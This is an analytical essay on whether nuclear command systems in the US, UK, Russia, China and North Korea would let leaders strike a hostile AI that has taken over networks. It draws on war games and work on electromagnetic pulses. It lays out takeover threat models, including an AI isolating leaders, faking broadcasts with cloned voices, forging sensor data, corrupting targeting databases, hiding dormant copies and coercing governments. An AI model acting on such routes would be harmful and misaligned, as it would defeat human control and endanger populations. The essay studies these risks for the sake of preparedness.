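The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported in 1998 that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson had apparently continued Eisenhower's policy. It also cited unnamed sources who said some elements still existed. According to Burr, the Pentagon kept part of the text secret in 2001, apparently because it related to then-current war plans. The public does not know whether any American commander holds such authority in 2026.

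Rules like Eisenhower's would probably not take effect in a quiet takeover, because losing contact was not enough. The orders to Strategic Air Command, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, applied if a nuclear attack on the United States "has in fact occurred" and the commander could not reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The commander also had to authenticate the attack through procedures the president had approved. An AI that cut every line to the commander in Omaha would still have to fake an attack and get it past those procedures.

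The instructions also specified the enemy, and permission to answer a Soviet attack did not extend to bombing a data centre. Pre-delegation of this kind would therefore not have helped humans strike an AI's hardware, even if every condition had been met.

### Letters in a submarine's safe

Britain always has one missile submarine on patrol. Gower (2019), a retired rear admiral who once oversaw policy on Britain's nuclear command system at the Ministry of Defence, describes that system in *United Kingdom* using public information. Only the prime minister can authorise a launch, but may name deputies to make that decision if he or she dies. Each new prime minister also writes a letter to the commander of each of the four missile submarines, for use if an attack has destroyed both the leadership and its means of sending orders.

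Forces News reports that the letter lies in a safe inside another safe. The letter is thought to contain one of four instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or place the submarine under American or Australian command. A commander could carry out an instruction to retaliate because British submarines need no outside code to launch their missiles.

Before opening the letter, the commander must complete a long series of checks to determine whether Britain has suffered such an attack. Gower calls the process complex and exhaustive but does not list the checks. According to a widely repeated story, one is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

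If the story about the radio check is true, an AI could stop a submarine's crew from opening the prime minister's letter by keeping normal broadcasts on the air. It could isolate the prime minister and use cloned voices to read ordinary news bulletins. The submarine would continue its patrol, and its crew would not break radio silence to verify the broadcasts. The prime minister would still be alive, so the deputies might not step in either, since Gower describes them as taking over when the prime minister dies.

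Convincing a submarine commander that Britain had been destroyed would be harder. The AI would have to silence the navy's signals as well as civilian broadcasts, and keep them silent while the commander worked through every check. No state could easily do that, but an AI that controlled the world's networks might come close, perhaps by accident if it shut them down for some other reason. The submarine's missiles are normally untargeted and at several days' notice to fire, which would give the crew more time to find out that Britain had survived.

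The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* raises the question of how a commander ordered to retaliate would know whom to strike. There might be reports of where the missiles came from after a real nuclear attack, but if the attack had been faked, any country the commander chose would be the wrong target.

The letters would matter only if no order got through. Gower writes that in more than 50 years of patrols, the system never failed to deliver a test firing message when required. The messages travel by several routes, at least one of which should survive a devastating nuclear attack. The tests did not include an intruder in the network, but a living prime minister who could reach one of the protected command sites would have a fair chance of sending a real order.

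### Russia's Perimeter

Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation, so in the 1980s their engineers developed Perimeter, a system Western writers often call Dead Hand. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book edited by the analyst Pavel Podvig, describes its command rockets. Each would broadcast the launch order and codes for 20 to 50 minutes as it flew over the missile fields. Missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their crews.

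People still decide whether to send the rockets, at least in the version that the Soviet Union seems to have deployed. A command centre can order retaliation without the leader under three conditions:

- The leader has given permission in advance, probably early in a crisis.
- The equipment confirms that the centre has lost contact with the leader.
- Sensors have recorded nuclear explosions on national territory.

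The designers had also planned an automatic mode. Once someone switched it on, the system would have fired the command rockets unless it received an order to stop within a set time. They dropped this plan because they might not have been able to stop the system.

Public accounts of Perimeter do not fully agree. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* cites a Wired report that describes a waiting period. If the links to the General Staff still worked and 15 minutes to an hour passed without more signs of attack, the system would operate on the assumption that someone was alive to give orders. Barrett's RAND paper *False Alarms, True Dangers* notes that Western analysts disagree about how much of the system Moscow ever put into service.

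In a quiet takeover, Perimeter would do nothing, because there would be no explosions for its sensors to record. But an AI that cut the leader's links during a crisis would remove one of the protections against a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on any day of the crisis there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the sensors mistake something else for a nuclear explosion, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that all the links are down. If the two are independent, both happen on one day in 10 million. If the AI keeps the links down, even without tampering with the sensors, both happen on one day in 10,000.

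Such mistakes are possible because other events resemble nuclear explosions. Barrett cites an estimate that about eight asteroids a year explode with the energy of at least 1,000 tons of TNT, though very few do so near Moscow. A terrorist's nuclear bomb would be even harder to tell from an American one. In one of Barrett's hypothetical cases, an official in a bunker feels a blast, sees that the links to headquarters are dead, and must decide whether to launch without any more information. An AI might also be able to forge the sensor readings if it got code onto the air-gapped system.

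Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, argued that Perimeter makes nuclear war less likely, according to Barrett. Leaders who trust the system believe their forces can retaliate even if the leaders themselves are killed, so they have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. This would be a real advantage against an AI that forged missile tracks, but a much smaller one if the AI could get into Perimeter itself.

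### When silence means no launch

China has put more weight on preventing an unauthorised launch. Cunningham (2020) writes that the Central Military Commission, the country's top military body, has commanded the missile forces directly since 1967. Orders pass from the commission to the missile force's headquarters, then to a base, a battalion and, by 2004, a launch company. When Chinese leaders have had to choose between strict control and a force more likely to survive an attack, they have chosen strict control, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People’s Republic of China*.

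The Washington Times (2024) reports that a US Air Force research institute concluded that Xi Jinping, the commission's chairman, holds the ultimate authority to launch and that China's regional military commands are probably outside the nuclear chain of command. Cutting the links between the commission and the missile bases might therefore be enough to prevent a Chinese launch. Officers who lost contact would not be expected to fire on their own. This is the safest arrangement described here if the worry is an AI provoking a nuclear war, but it is among the worst for a Chinese leader who wants to use a nuclear weapon against the AI. China may have secret plans for the loss of its leadership, and it has a reason to make them because its missile submarines can be hard to reach.

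North Korea's 2022 nuclear law provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack by hostile forces endangers its nuclear command system. Nobody outside the country knows how, or whether, its forces would carry this out. Read literally, the law does not require a nuclear explosion first, so an AI that broke into the command system could trigger a strike if officers blamed the intrusion on a foreign enemy.

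### What wider authority costs

Letting more people order a launch strengthens positive control, because the AI has to isolate all of them to block an order. But it also weakens negative control, because the AI can choose which of them to deceive. Suppose a president has a 30 percent chance of getting an order through, and an AI has a 1 percent chance of tricking the president into a launch. If seven people can each give the order and the same figures apply independently to each, the chance that at least one can get an order through rises to 92 percent, and the chance that the AI tricks at least one rises to about 7 percent.

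The figures are invented, but every arrangement for replacing a lost leader involves a similar trade-off. It is mildest for succession, because only one person is supposed to hold authority at a time, though an AI might persuade two people that they each hold it. An automatic system would still work if everyone in the chain of command were cut off, but nobody would be left to notice if the attack it detected was false.

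Conditions on when commanders may act can reduce the danger, as Eisenhower's did, but a condition that an AI cannot easily fake may also be one that an AI takeover never meets. For example, a commander who has to wait for an explosion on home soil is hard to fool, but could not act in a takeover without explosions.

*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a later article by the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, finds the same tension in the design of networks. A state with only a few command centres can keep rogue officers from launching, but losing those centres might disable the whole system. If leaders doubt that their forces could retaliate after a first strike, they may give crews the authority to launch, which makes an accident more likely. An AI could therefore weaken a state's control over its weapons just by making its leaders fear losing their command centres.

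### A war game about hackable command

Schneider had already studied how people respond to that fear. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes an experiment in which 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of an invented nuclear state. In the first scenario, a neighbour of equal strength had stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and then taken over the region. In the second, more violent scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first. Playing both scenarios took about three hours.

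The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four groups. Teams in one group learned that the enemy could probably hack their nuclear command and stop them from launching for an unknown length of time. Teams in a second group learned that they could do this to the enemy. A third group had both the vulnerability and the capability, and a control group had neither.

The players did not act as many scholars had predicted, with states whose command was vulnerable striking early, before they lost the ability. No team launched a nuclear weapon in the first scenario. In the second, 9 percent did, and all of them could hack the enemy. Among teams that could hack the enemy, 21 percent of those with no weakness of their own used nuclear weapons, compared with 11 percent of those that had one. If the two groups were about equal in size, that is a difference of roughly three teams, so it is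 weak evidence.

Teams that were only vulnerable were the least likely to put their forces on alert in the second scenario. In that group, 60 percent of players in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would work. This restraint is reassuring about war between states, but it also suggests that an AI might prevent a launch without blocking any orders, if it convinced leaders that it could block them.

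Many vulnerable teams (the researchers do not give a number) also looked for ways to launch without their command system. Some handed launch authority to lower-level commanders, and others planned to make retaliation automatic, partly to show the enemy that hacking would not disarm them. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell the enemy about this order. In an AI takeover, such an order could start a nuclear war between two countries that had not attacked each other, because the AI would only have to disrupt one country's command system and let its commanders blame the other.

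War games can show which options occur to people under pressure and how they justify them to one another. Random assignment also makes it reasonable to attribute differences between the groups to what the researchers told them. But the percentages are poor estimates of what real leaders would do, because the players faced no live opponent and no consequences, and only 16 percent said they had nuclear expertise. The researchers deliberately made the hack more powerful than they thought likely in practice, which brings the game closer to the scenario here. The players knew who their enemy was, though, and no team had to consider that an AI might be imitating the neighbour.

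### Should the United States build a dead hand?

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue that the United States should do deliberately what some of those teams improvised. They propose an AI system that would detect an attack, choose a response from options the president had already approved, and direct the forces to carry it out. Their reason is that new weapons are leaving presidents too little time. A hypersonic cruise missile, for example, might arrive six minutes after launch.

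They consider three alternatives. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, such as missiles on trucks and trains, but it would have to accept the attack first. It could strike as soon as intelligence showed that an enemy was preparing to attack, an option they call antithetical to American values. Or it could place missiles close to its rivals, leaving them equally little time to respond, which might lead them to agree to arms control. They admit that the AI option also has weaknesses. One is that a program cannot practise on real nuclear wars the way it can learn Go by playing repeatedly.

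Their follow-up for War on the Rocks, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, proposes that the president go through possible attacks with advisers soon after an election and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would remind the president of the closest choice during an attack. In automatic mode, which the president could switch on in a crisis, it would carry out that choice itself. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree on what the sensors showed, and a person would step in if they did not. The article opposes using a general AI for this and rejects comparisons with films in which the machine turns on its makers.

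But a hostile AI could feed the system false data from outside, and algorithms of different designs can all be wrong in the same way when given the same false data. In automatic mode, a forged attack would have to get past only the software, not several groups of officers and a president. The Soviet designers faced a similar choice and rejected the automatic version, even though they had a stronger fear of losing their leaders in a first strike. Schneider and colleagues also warn that delegating or automating launch can lead to dangerous mistakes, and they recommend networks with more separate paths and fewer central hubs.

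The case for responding quickly is also weaker for a country whose submarines would survive an attack. The proposed system would not help humans use nuclear weapons against an AI, because it responds to incoming missiles and an AI takeover might not involve any.

The peacetime meeting that Lowther and McGiffin suggest would be useful even without automation. They point out that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, so a president would face the decision for the first time during an attack. The meeting could include a case that no known arrangement covers, in which the forces lose contact with every leader but see no sign of a nuclear attack. The president could decide in advance how long crews should wait, whom they should try to reach and what they should refuse to do, and the crews could keep these instructions on paper.

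## Whether surviving command would give humans a usable option

Suppose a president can still order a launch after a hostile AI has seized the world's networks, and some crews would receive the order and carry it out. The order would help against the AI only if five other conditions were met. Leaders would have to know they were fighting an AI and where it was running. Crews would have to be able to aim at targets that no war plan lists. Enough weapons would have to launch. Other nuclear powers would have to recognise that the launch was not an attack on them. And leaders would have to accept the damage, whatever the AI threatened or offered.

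Even if each of these is fairly likely, all five together may not be. If each had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it (an invented figure), the chance of all five being true would be about 17 percent.

### Who the enemy is, and where

Players in the Robot Insurgency exercise, whose results Smith and colleagues published in October 2025, did not know for the first half who had attacked them. The attacker had taken over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were under way around the world. What players wanted to do depended on whom they blamed. If the attacker was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was a terrorist group, they might want a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China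 immediately to lock down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

In the second half, set a week later, the organisers told players that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun taking over factories. Real leaders would have to work this out from evidence on networks that the AI controlled. The exercise is good evidence that attribution matters, but it therefore does not show how long attribution would take. It was also small, with about 50 participants across the four runs, 17 of them current or former officials.

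Once they knew, players in every run wanted to attack the AI but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

An AI that openly ran factories would be easy to identify, but finding all of it would be harder. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI under attack may install dormant copies on scattered devices and restart itself when people become less vigilant. Leaders might locate its largest data centres by their electricity use and still miss those copies.

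Knowing where the AI is also weakens the case for using a nuclear weapon on it. Vermeer argues that if authorities can identify specific targets, they would probably do better to cut the power to a group of data centres or to a region. Soldiers or conventional bombs might also be enough. Nuclear weapons could do what these options could not if the data centres were in a country that refused to act and other forces could not reach them, but the launch would then be a nuclear attack on that country. They might also be useful if leaders did not know where the AI was and wanted to damage electronics across a whole region, but that would take many weapons and hurt everyone living there.

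### Giving a weapon a new target

American planners normally choose targets from an adversary's facilities and forces, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*. Military commands nominate a target, and the Defense Intelligence Agency assesses how well it would withstand a nuclear explosion. Engineers model the structure, estimate its response to a range of yields, and store the results in a database. Planners then match weapons to targets, choose exact aim points, and check details such as flight times and which countries a weapon would fly over.

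Much of this work depends on computers. According to Welsh (2014), Strategic Command's planning network supports planning both in advance and during a crisis. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner explain in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) that changing targets quickly requires databases of satellite images and other intelligence, software to rank the targets, and networks to carry the results to the forces. Officers review the changes and can override them. But if an AI has altered the database an officer uses to check a data centre's position, the officer could approve a strike on the wrong building.

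An older account, Citizendium's *Single Integrated Operational Plan*, describes a planning cycle of up to 18 months, with about three quarters of the targets in Russia. It also mentions general options, dating from the 1990s, for threats from outside Russia and China. Planners have therefore considered unexpected enemies, though presumably not an AI running in data centres.

A land-based missile's guidance computer stores data for only a few targets, according to Jackson's declassified RAND study, *Dynamic Retargeting for U.S. Strategic Forces* (1982). A crew can switch the missile between stored targets, but to hit anything else, someone has to calculate new data and load it. A U.S. Air Force instruction on the Minuteman force covers the delivery of targeting data to missile units on compact discs. An AI could not rewrite a disc while a courier was carrying it, although it might already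 have corrupted the computer that produced the disc.

Nobody can predict where a submarine will be, so its own fire-control computer calculates the missile's course just before launch, from the positions of the submarine and the target. In principle, the crew might need only a list of coordinates to aim at new targets. A position accurate to about ten metres takes roughly 20 characters, so 150 new targets would take about 3,000. That is far more than an emergency action message contains, but a radio link carrying 50 bits a second could send them in eight minutes. Proving that the list was genuine would be harder, because a paper card can hold codes only for orders that someone wrote in advance.

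Jackson concluded that retargeting would be a serious problem mainly in a full-scale nuclear war, when damage might leave gaps in the chain from planners to crews. In lesser crises, most of the organisations involved would be undamaged and working normally. An AI takeover fits neither case well, because the buildings and planners would survive, but the planners could not be sure of their data.

Planners could solve much of this in peacetime, since data centres and power stations do not move, and keep the plans on discs and paper. But the target list would go out of date quickly, and planners would be reluctant to include some targets. Vermeer cites an estimate that 50 to 70 percent of all internet traffic in 2016 passed through data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, a suburban county outside Washington, so an American plan to destroy the AI's hardware might have to include targets there.

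To create a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), humans would have to aim a warhead at a point high above the targets and detonate it there instead of near the ground. Vermeer lists the availability of suitable weapons as an assumption.

### How many weapons would have to respond

A HEMP damages electronics mainly through a very fast first pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and other conductors. According to Vermeer, the field on the ground peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. Above a certain yield, increasing a bomb's yield further hardly strengthens the field, so covering more ground at full strength takes more bombs.

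Exploding the bomb higher does not avoid this. CSIS's *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions* says the pulse is strongest when the bomb explodes at about 75 kilometres. Above 100 kilometres, an explosion affects a larger area but much more weakly. Vermeer estimates that a burst below 100 kilometres could affect more than a million square kilometres, but that the field would exceed 75 percent of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres.

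The contiguous United States is about 8 million square kilometres, so at 100,000 square kilometres per explosion, it would take about 80 explosions to cover. Vermeer gives a range of 50 to 100. In a second, deliberately extreme example, the pulse has to cover a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, which would take about 150. Crews could not set off all these weapons at once, because each explosion ionises the air, which has to recover before the next one. Nobody knows how long that takes. Commanders would therefore need radios that keep working after the first pulses.

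Deterrence between states requires much less. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nikita Lalwani explains that it rests on second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating strike of one's own. The retaliation only has to do more damage than the enemy's leaders would accept, and a few surviving weapons may be enough. It does not have to disarm the enemy or destroy any particular target.

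An order that reached only part of a country's nuclear force might be enough to punish a state but not to disable an AI. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a country fires 200 warheads at 200 cities, and each has only a 5 percent chance of destroying its target. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying at least one city is still above 99.99 percent. If the warheads are instead aimed at 200 data centres, and each has a 95 percent chance of success, the probability of destroying all 200 is about 1 in 28,500. Aiming two warheads at each data centre, which planners call layering, would raise that probability to about 61 percent but would take 400 warheads.

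Leaders might not need to destroy every data centre, though. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing an AI, or taking away its ability to operate freely, from eliminating it. An AI that had lost nine tenths of its computing power might no longer be able to keep engineers out of the networks. They could then remove what was left of it, provided they finished before it rebuilt.

More basically, Vermeer questions whether strong fields would wreck the hardware at all. A building with metal walls and no windows weakens the field tenfold, and large computing facilities may be better shielded than most buildings. No one can find out without setting off a real HEMP. The pulse might work better against the power grid, partly because long wires pick up more energy than short ones. Data centres that survived the pulse would then stop when their generators ran out of fuel, but so would hospitals and water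 pumps.

### What other nuclear powers would see

Vermeer warns that a HEMP attack on other countries' infrastructure would look exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike unless the United States had credibly explained its intentions. Even partner nations might respond with nuclear weapons. A launch at another country might alarm Russia, because missiles flying from Montana to much of Asia would cross Russia. CSIS notes that explosions at greater heights would also do more harm to satellites. If they disabled Russian or Chinese warning satellites, the loss would match what officers in those countries might expect at the start of a surprise attack.

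American leaders would want to explain themselves before launching. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 carried typed messages, which operators encrypted with paper tapes delivered through their embassies. An AI could have cut the hotline's cables, but it could not have forged a message without a copy of the tape. The hotline has since moved to satellites and computers, and the public does not know how well it would withstand an AI that controlled the networks around it.

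Players in all four runs of the Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a back channel to China that the two governments had set up before any crisis. In one run, players pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so ordinary calls would be unreliable. The Institute for Security and Technology, which published Cortino's *IST at STRATCOM* (2026), has a project called CATALINK to build a resilient global communications system for preventing conflicts or stopping them from escalating. Such a link would be most useful if governments had already installed it and practised using it.

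Getting a message through would be easier than getting other leaders to believe it. A government planning a real first strike would have good reason to say that its missiles were aimed at an AI. Codes could prove that the message came from the American president but not that it was true. The AI might also reach the other leaders first. The forum post *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* warns that an AI with access to phones and surveillance devices could watch people make their plans, and recommends secure rooms and channels for decision-makers. Without these protections, the AI could send Moscow a genuine American launch plan and omit the reason for it.

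However, if an AI had seized networks everywhere, Russian and Chinese leaders would already be losing control of theirs, which would make the American explanation much more believable. Each country could also agree to strike only hardware on its own territory, in front of foreign observers. An explosion high above Virginia would worry Moscow much less than missiles crossing the Arctic. But governments that trusted one another enough to arrange this could probably also agree to cut the power to their data centres, and would then have less need for nuclear weapons.

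### The damage, and what the AI could offer

A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse would be worth using only if it hurt the AI's plans more than it hurt people's ability to survive and keep fighting. Vermeer is not confident that it would. An AI with shielded robots or stored backups might recover while people still lacked the electricity, telephones and computers they needed to oppose it. Gruetzemacher, who is more willing to consider extreme measures, proposes making them bearable by protecting food and medicine supplies and adding backup power beforehand. Leaders would be more likely to order a drastic step if they expected most people to survive it, so these preparations might do as much to make the nuclear option usable as adding another radio link.

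The AI could act before leaders reached a decision, by threatening to shut down the power grids and telephone networks it already held in any country that prepared a strike. It could also offer to restore services to countries that stayed out of the fight. If even one nuclear power accepted, the others would have to worry about that country's reaction as well as the AI's.

Leaders would have good reason to distrust such an offer, because an AI that controlled the networks could break its promise at any time. They might accept anyway if the alternative was to wreck their own power grid for an uncertain result. There is very little evidence about how they would choose. Vermeer deliberately leaves out attempts to deter, coerce or persuade an AI, but calls them likely to be critical to any overall strategy. In the Robot Insurgency exercise, the AI never communicated, and players asked for help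 understanding its motives.

### Whether the threat alone would restrain an AI

A nuclear option might be useful without being used, provided the AI feared it. The AI's need for people to maintain its data centres and power supply is another restraint. *Lessons from the Cold War*, a forum post, predicts that this protection will fade as AI gains control of infrastructure and robots, and suggests designing data centres that need people to operate them. Unlike a nuclear threat, such dependence would work without a leader having to give an order. But it would only discourage the AI from killing everyone, and the AI could still try to rule the workers it needed.

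A nuclear threat would work only if the AI believed that leaders would carry it out. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, observe that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to risk a Russian counterstrike. An AI could exploit the same limit by moving in small steps, taking over a port one month and a payment system the next, with no single step bad enough to justify dozens of nuclear explosions.

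Goldstein and Salib also discuss how a weak state could deter rival states without aiming its nuclear weapons. It could hide a stockpile and threaten to detonate it in place, which might cause a nuclear winter. The threat would work much less well against an AI, because cold and darkness would ruin harvests but leave most computers running. Only an AI that still needed people would have much to lose.

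A threat also works better if the other side can stay safe by holding back. The United States and the Soviet Union could each expect to survive if neither attacked. People who discovered a hostile AI would probably try to shut it down even if it behaved well from then on, so it would gain little from restraint. A nuclear threat might give it a reason to attack nuclear command first.

Fragile hardware could still make an AI cautious. Like Vermeer, it could not be sure whether its data centres would survive a HEMP, and if it could not yet make its own chips, a mistake might be fatal. The threat would probably influence such an AI, but the AI might respond by delaying a takeover until it had moved copies into shielded buildings and built the robots it needed, which would weaken the threat.

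### Why timing may decide

Nuclear command would probably work best at the start of a takeover, before the AI had got into military suppliers or begun cutting links, but the case for using nuclear weapons would also be weakest then. Leaders might know only of an unexplained cyberattack and 26 deaths, as the players did at first, and no president would respond to that with dozens of nuclear explosions. By the time the threat to humanity was beyond doubt, the AI might have had months to undermine the command system.

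Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance that command would work is 95 percent in the first week, 50 percent after three months and 10 percent after a year, while the chance that leaders would be willing to use it rises from 1 percent to 40 percent and then 90 percent. If the two are independent at each point, the chance of having both is about 1 percent in the first week, 20 percent after three months and 9 percent after a year. Better-protected communications and faster attribution would each raise the later figures.

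Governments have not agreed on clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, according to Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

People who argue for acting early usually propose means other than nuclear weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter one another from seizing AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* recalls Yudkowsky's 2023 argument that countries should be willing to launch airstrikes on a rogue data centre to enforce a ban on advanced AI. It notes that this depends on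 being able to monitor AI progress and interrupt it in time. Both proposals are aimed at states that are building AI, before anyone has lost control of it. Sabotage and airstrikes could also start wars, but a government could consider them at a stage when a nuclear launch would be unthinkable.

Nuclear weapons would therefore matter mostly during a period when nuclear command still worked but engineers could no longer cut the AI's power and conventional forces could no longer bomb its hardware. Such a period is plausible, because governments protect nuclear command much better than power grids. A president would have to recognise it while it lasted and have a plan ready. Players in the Robot Insurgency exercise thought the United States had not planned even for the much milder response of identifying the compromised systems and shutting them down.
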